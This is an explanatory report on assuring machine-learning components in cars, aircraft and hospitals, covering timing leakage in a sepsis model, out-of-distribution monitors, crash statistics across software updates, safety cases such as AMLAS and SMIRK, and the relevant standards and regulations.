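Much of the difference between good and bad scores comes from timing. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, evaluated the model at the same university. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the entire hospital stay, but 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance on predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. Its scores had partly reflected the tests and drugs that doctors ordered because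 they already suspected it.

Unlike the faults in the two crashes, this one would have shown up in tests of the model alone if the developer had cut off each patient's data at the point where an alert could still help. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and had advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training may improve the fit, but it gives each hospital a different model, so neither the Michigan figures nor a neighbouring hospital's results apply to it directly.

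### Monitors and their false alarms

Few hospitals or car companies can wait for an outside study, so many systems include a monitor that checks for problems while they run. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data, and a drift detector checks for gradual changes over many inputs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes between the conditions a system is meant for and the conditions its model has learned. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign lies outside the intended conditions, while a rare European sign lies within them but may have appeared too few times in training for the network to recognize it. A monitor that checks only the country, the weather and the road type would miss the problem with the rare European sign.

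*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects such a monitor to the rest of a vehicle. In the paper's simulation, cars drive in a convoy and read speed-limit signs. For each picture, a method called SafeML measures how far the values in the red, green and blue channels lie from those in the training pictures. It then estimates the probability that a distance that large would arise by chance. If the probability is 1% or less for any channel, the monitor marks the network's answer as unreliable.

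A probability model combines this warning with the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the quality of the distance sensors. If the sign reading is unreliable, the car falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. A confidence score for the network would not, on its own, change what the car does.

If the probabilities are accurate, this threshold makes each channel raise a false alarm for 1% of ordinary pictures, so the three together do so for up to 3%. At 20 frames a second, that is up to one false alarm every 1.7 seconds. The system could wait for several warnings in a row, but it would then react later to a real problem.

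Measured error rates show the same trade-off. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) set two detectors to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On one pair of image collections, a simple detector wrongly accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar pictures, and their improved version accepted 4.3%. Even on this fairly easy test, where the unfamiliar pictures came from an unrelated collection, the improved detector rejected one familiar picture in 20.

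When real problems are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 3% of the others. Only about 3% of its alarms are then genuine, and staff soon learn to ignore them all.

These detectors can also mislead because unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors, and familiar-looking ones sometimes do. A network may read a sign correctly in unusual light but misread it because of a small sticker that barely changes the picture's overall colours. A monitor that checks only inputs also cannot detect a change in what those inputs mean. If a hospital starts ordering a blood test for every patient instead of only for those who look ill, an order no longer signals the same risk. Detecting this change requires the true outcomes, which may take days or months to arrive.

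In both crashes, a check on the system's own outputs would have been more useful than a check on its inputs. The car should be cautious when an object's label changes several times in four seconds, whatever the object is, or when a pedestrian disappears from the tracker right after a collision. Neither rule requires a comparison with the training data, though developers would have to measure how often each one brakes the car unnecessarily.

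### What an update does to the record

A field record describes how a system behaved with the software versions it was running at the time. An update can remove the cause of an old crash and introduce the cause of a new one. Even retraining a model on the same data can change how it behaves in unusual conditions.

If Waymo had to restart its safety record with each new release, its fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that the release has no more of them than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles. It would need about 271 million such miles, as many as in the whole record, to show that the release matches Waymo's own past rate. Less serious injuries give an earlier warning. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the fleet would have an 86% chance of detecting the change after about 16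 million miles, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks, but a fleet of 100 cars would need most of a year even if it drove day and night.

Waymo reports a single crash rate for all its software releases combined and defends this as common practice in road-safety research. The combined rate is reasonable evidence about the company's process for developing and approving software. Teoh and colleagues note that studies of the programme in 2017, 2024 and 2026 found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below those of human drivers, while the software and the service area kept changing. If the next release comes from the same process, this record is a good reason to expect a similar crash rate.

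The combined injury rate is weaker evidence about any particular release. If one release had ten times the usual injury rate but drove only 1% of the miles, the combined rate would rise by 9%, which is well within the uncertainty. Publishing miles and crashes for each release would let outsiders look for such cases, although many releases would have too few miles to judge. For those, the developer has to rely on the tests it ran before release, including replays of every serious failure on record.

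## Safety arguments, standards and official approval

A proof about training data, a stop-sign experiment and a crash record each cover part of a pipeline, so someone has to judge whether together they justify putting a car on the road. In many industries, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A regulator or an independent assessor can then accept it, reject it or ask for more.

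### How a safety case joins the evidence

The argument starts from a claim about the complete system and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test, a proof or a document to support. For the car, the top claim might be that it fails to stop before the line in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. The table shows one possible division.

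| Stage | Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training pictures cover night, rain and partly hidden signs | Counts for each condition, before and after preparation |
| Training | Every retrained model meets the same requirements | Stress tests of several models with different random seeds |
| Export | The car's program gives the same answers as the tested network | A bound on rounding errors, or tests on the car's own computer |
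| Detection | The network finds the sign before the car has to brake | Miss rates and lengths of runs of misses at each distance |
| Tracking, planning and braking | The car stops despite occasional misses | Simulations and track tests |
| Operation | The company notices new failures and reacts to them | Monitoring records and replays of earlier failures |

Evidence in one row often depends on a claim in another. For example, miss rates the team measured on a workstation support the detection claim only if the export claim holds. The same condition applies to a robustness certificate.

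Writing down the claims can also expose a fault that the tests miss, such as the hospital database's switch from feet to metres. A complete safety case would have included the claim that the wards send heights in the same unit as the training data. Anyone looking for evidence of that would have had to check both the wards' data and the training data.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

Researchers at the University of York published the AMLAS guide (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It divides the work on a learned component into six stages and provides a template for the safety argument at each stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an experimental braking system, and the complete safety case is published along with the code. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object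 ahead, a YOLO network determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian.

AMLAS begins with scoping, in which developers describe the component's role, its operating conditions and the safety requirement it must help meet. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, because sudden, unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision that the driver can do little to prevent. Its operational design domain is deliberately narrow, limited to a single pedestrian on a rural road in daylight with no other traffic.

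The requirements stage turns this into figures that a team can test. SMIRK's network must find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive pictures, it may miss the pedestrian at most once. If misses were independent, a network with a 7% miss rate would meet this limit in only about 96% of sequences, and it would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to reach 99%. The sequence requirement is therefore stricter than the 93% requirement, and limits short clusters of misses.

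Under AMLAS, data management should produce data that are relevant to the operating conditions, cover them completely, are accurately labelled and are balanced between cases. The simulator supplied both SMIRK's pictures and their labels. The team kept separate data sets for training, checks during development and final verification.

During model learning, the developers train the network and record why they chose its design and settings. During model verification, they test it on data not used in training. The SMIRK team also examined the network's results for separate groups of pictures, since a good average can hide poor detection of groups such as children or distant pedestrians.

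Deployment, the last stage, puts the network into the complete system. SMIRK has a safety cage, a second network that tries to reproduce each picture. It rejects pictures it reproduces badly, because they probably don't resemble the training data. The simulated tests included checks that the car would brake for pedestrians but not for simple geometric shapes.

The conclusion in the paper's title applies only to this small simulated world. The training and verification images and the system tests all came from the same simulator, so an unrealistic feature of its images could help the network at every stage without any test revealing it. The safety case does not cover real rain, dirty lenses or crowds. AMLAS also takes the system's safety requirements as given, and the York group published separate guidance, SACE, for the safety argument about the complete system.

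### From a risk target to a miss rate

Figures such as SMIRK's 93% need a justification. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that earlier work rarely explains how such figures follow from a safety objective, and proposes a method that starts from the acceptable risk. Pai illustrates the method with a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network checks each camera image for the sign, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough of 12 successive images.

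The number 12 follows from the aircraft's speed and brakes. At 30 knots (15.4 m/s), a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 m to stop. Detection must begin at 85 m, which leaves 19 m, or 1.2 seconds, for the pictures.

Aviation guidance bases the acceptable failure rate on the severity of the consequences. A faulty warning counts as minor here because pilots also watch for the signs, so the limit is one failure per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, divides this limit among the components. The sign detector's share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights, which Pai halves because there are two signs per flight on average. The remaining requirements follow from that figure.

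| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warning function | At most 1 failure per 1,000 flight hours |
| Sign detector, including the confirmation rule | Fewer than 2 missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations |
| Confirmation rule | Confirms a sign that the network found in at least 6 of 12 pictures |
| Network | Misses the sign in at most 10% of pictures |

The detector fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 pictures. If the network misses each picture independently with probability m, the probability of failure is

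P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. With m = 0.1, this gives 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. The limit of 2 in 10,000 corresponds to m ≈ 0.124, so the 10% requirement leaves some margin.

The network could miss about 17% of pictures if five detections were enough to confirm a sign, but only about 8% if seven were required. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too lenient.

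The most doubtful assumption is that misses in different pictures are independent. Suppose that a low sun makes the network miss 60% of pictures in 1% of approaches, and that its miss rate is 9.5% otherwise. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the detector fails in about two-thirds of the low-sun approaches, which raises the overall failure rate to about 0.67%, or 33 times the limit. In the extreme case, where the network misses the same tenth of the signs in every picture, the failure rate is 10%, or 500 times the limit.

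Pai accepts that successive video frames are not independent but says the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which the team then has to verify with realistic sequences. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a measured miss rate below 10% cannot show that the detector meets its safety objective. The team has to test complete approaches, and by the zero-failure bound it needs about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 2 in 10,000 fail.

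Pai also calculates that it takes at least 26,393 independent pictures to estimate the miss rate per picture closely enough. Twelve pictures from the same approach count as fewer than twelve towards this total because they aren't independent.

The calculation also omits robustness. Pai suggests dividing the 12.4% between ordinary misses and those caused by disturbed or abnormal inputs, but leaves the method for future work.

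### Rules for road vehicles

The table lists the main documents on learned components in vehicles and aircraft, along with the relevant European law. Only the UN regulation sets numerical performance limits for the complete vehicle.

| Document | Subject | Status in December 2026 | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction | Published in 2022 | A process, with risk limits that the developer justifies |
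| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 | A process from data to monitoring |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Required behaviour, with some exact limits |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft equipment | Draft | A development and assurance process |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal from November 2025 | Detailed specifications |
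| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | An "appropriate" level of robustness |

For cars, the older standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers cases in which everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera network that overlooks a sign in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.)

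*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a rating under ISO 26262 is not enough, using the example of a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and offers the function. ISO 26262 gives this hazard the lowest rating, partly because the driver remains responsible, and so requires only ordinary quality management. ISO 21448 requires a further risk assessment of the same situation, because people could be hurt and the driver might not regain control in time.

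ISO/PAS 8800 covers earlier stages of the pipeline as well. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must link each safety requirement to the dataset requirements, in both directions, so that anyone can trace which data support which requirement. They test the model, then the model with the processing steps before and after it, and finally the complete system. They monitor the system after release, and any modified version needs new approval before it goes back into operation. A retrained network would therefore need new approval even if its design had not changed.

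The developer chooses the numerical limits. For the motorway function, Abbaspour and colleagues propose that GPS errors of 5 m, camera noise or moderate weather should reduce accuracy by less than 1%. They also require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The last two limits are hard to reconcile. At five readings a second, ten hours contain 180,000 readings, so 99% accuracy would allow up to 1,800 false classifications. The limits agree only if the second one counts something else, such as complete episodes in which the car wrongly offers the function.

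ISO 21448 likewise leaves the developer to justify the acceptable level of risk, for instance by showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. The developer then translates that level into targets for particular types of scenario. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. Demonstrating this by driving alone would take about three million kilometres without such an event.

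Deliberate attacks fall largely under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434 on vehicle cybersecurity. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine that standard's threat analysis with the hazard analysis of ISO 26262. They rate training-data poisoning as a high risk, partly because they consider it easy. They conclude that the existing standards, even together, do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

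Outside the car industry, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC started the 22440 series to provide them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples.

### Rules for aircraft

Under DO-178C, the established aviation standard for software, developers follow a process whose strictness depends on how serious a failure would be. The standard does not assign a failure probability to a program. The process assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and trace each requirement to the code, but a trained network has no line of code that recognizes a sign.

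The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has worked on this problem since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish its process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example applications and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

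EASA, the European aviation regulator, published a first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and a new draft of its detailed guidance in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework in the rules for each part of aviation.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists the evidence an authority should request. Applicants should explain how they selected and labelled the data, how they verified the model's performance and robustness, and how they will detect gradual changes in the data after release. They also have to connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment. The paper does not specify a robustness method or a minimum score. EASA asks for effort in proportion to the risk and says that introducing AI must not lower the expected level of safety.

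Under one principle in the paper, an AI tool that an organisation uses may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A program that automatically labels runway pictures for training could therefore need its own assessment, even though it isn't used in flight.

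### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate" degree over its whole lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and take measures against attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article therefore covers threats in both training and use, but it doesn't specify how many poisoned examples a model must withstand or how to test this. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

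Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) described these standards as still to come. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives their delay as one reason for postponing the obligations, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

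Article 15 does not apply directly to every regulated product. Annex I of the act divides product laws into Sections A and B. Only a few of the act's articles apply to Section B, which includes the laws on cars and civil aviation, according to the text in ETO's online collection of AI laws. The requirements apply to those products through their sectors' own rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B.

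Medical devices belong to Section A, so a hospital's diagnostic model could fall directly under Article 15. However, the amendment lets the Commission limit particular requirements where the sector's law already gives equivalent protection.

### What regulators have approved

Official approvals mostly concern the behaviour of a complete product in a narrow setting. In December 2021, Germany's motor vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which takes over driving in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The approval followed UN Regulation No. 157, which sets an exact limit for one kind of emergency. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds

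v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. For a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The rule concerns the whole chain from camera to brakes, so it applies whether the car detects the other vehicle with a neural network or by some other means. It does not specify how often a network may miss a vehicle in a single picture.

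In April 2018 the US medical regulator, the FDA, authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. Its developers tested the complete system, including the camera and the clinic staff who operated it, in a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease, exceeding the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance. The authorisation applied to adults with diabetes and to a specified camera, so a hospital could not assume it covered other patients or equipment.

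The FDA can also authorise later changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the planned modifications, the tests that each new version must pass and the possible effects on patients. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. When a manufacturer regularly retrains a model, the approval therefore depends partly on the quality of the repeated tests. The variation between models trained with different random seeds is a good reason to include stress tests.

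A certificate's title can mislead readers about what the assessor examined. An early product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, issued in May 2026, went to a hardware block that encrypts network traffic. The block can be part of a vehicle that uses AI, but it contains no learned model, so the certificate provides no evidence that anyone has successfully applied the standard to a perception network.

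### What practitioners want from an audit

With so many details left open, auditors need to agree on what to examine. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) derives 43 general requirements for a robustness audit from 74 studies, selected from 2,890 publication records. When 128 practitioners rated each requirement, 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement.

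The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply-chain dependencies. The literature had underrepresented this concern, although many teams build on downloaded networks, cloud services and numerical libraries that others can change. Nobody has rated the new requirement yet.

Owotogbe and colleagues also distinguish between auditors who can only query the system, those who can also inspect the model's weights, and those who have the code, data and development records. In the case of the script that drops every night-time picture, an auditor who thought to test detection at night might discover through queries that it was poor, but would need the code and the raw data to find the cause.

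The survey is good evidence that practitioners find the list sensible, but weak evidence that an audit based on it would find more faults, because it is easy to agree that a check is relevant even if performing it can be expensive. No one has yet tested the requirements in real robustness audits. Researchers could do so by giving auditors pipelines with planted faults, such as a wrong unit or a leaked test set, and comparing how many they find with and without the list.

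### The dispute over safety cases

The best-known argument against safety cases comes from the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger and that its preparation had been little more than paperwork. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years.

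Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm. For example, a pipeline's developer can cite high certified accuracy, many simulations without a failure and millions of miles on the road, but leave out that the certificate covers only tiny changes, that the simulator doesn't model snow and that the miles were driven with earlier software.

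Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write and review them. Haddon-Cave himself recommended shorter, more focused documents called "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to search for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they resolved each one. For the claim that the car detects signs at night, a defeater could be that data preparation removed the night-time pictures. Dropping safety cases would not remove the underlying problem, because a developer who follows a checklist still relies on an argument that the checklist is sufficient, even though nobody has to write that argument down.

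Both sides have a point, and the evidence is mainly individual cases and experience. Nimrod shows that a safety case can give false reassurance, but not that engineers would have found the danger without one. The replies are most convincing where someone other than the developer looks for defeaters and has access to the data and code. A case that the developer writes and reviews alone gives little protection against the bias Leveson describes.

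*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, lists safety cases as one technique among several, alongside software testing and model-based verification, without taking a side in this dispute. It describes the standard UL 4600 as a good example of how to develop safety cases. UL 4600 covers autonomous products and requires evidence and reasoning for each safety claim.

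Some of the report's recommendations would nevertheless reduce one-sidedness. The report calls for a verification team, separate from the developers, that specifies and collects its own data. It also proposes dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, with stricter accuracy targets where errors would do more harm. A developer could then no longer offset poor detection of pedestrians at night with excellent results on empty motorways in daylight.

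The National Academies are sceptical of the evidence available for such cases. They find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. They also consider formal robustness methods too restrictive and unable to scale to large networks, so verification depends on testing. Researchers have since built certifiable classifiers with over a billion parameters, which weakens the objection about scale but not the one about restrictiveness.

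To estimate how well a system recognizes unfamiliar objects, a team has to assume that the unfamiliar objects in its tests resemble those the system will encounter later. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption in advance, which limits what any safety case can establish before release. A safety case should therefore list it as an open assumption, along with the observations that would refute it and who has the authority to take the system out of service if they occur.
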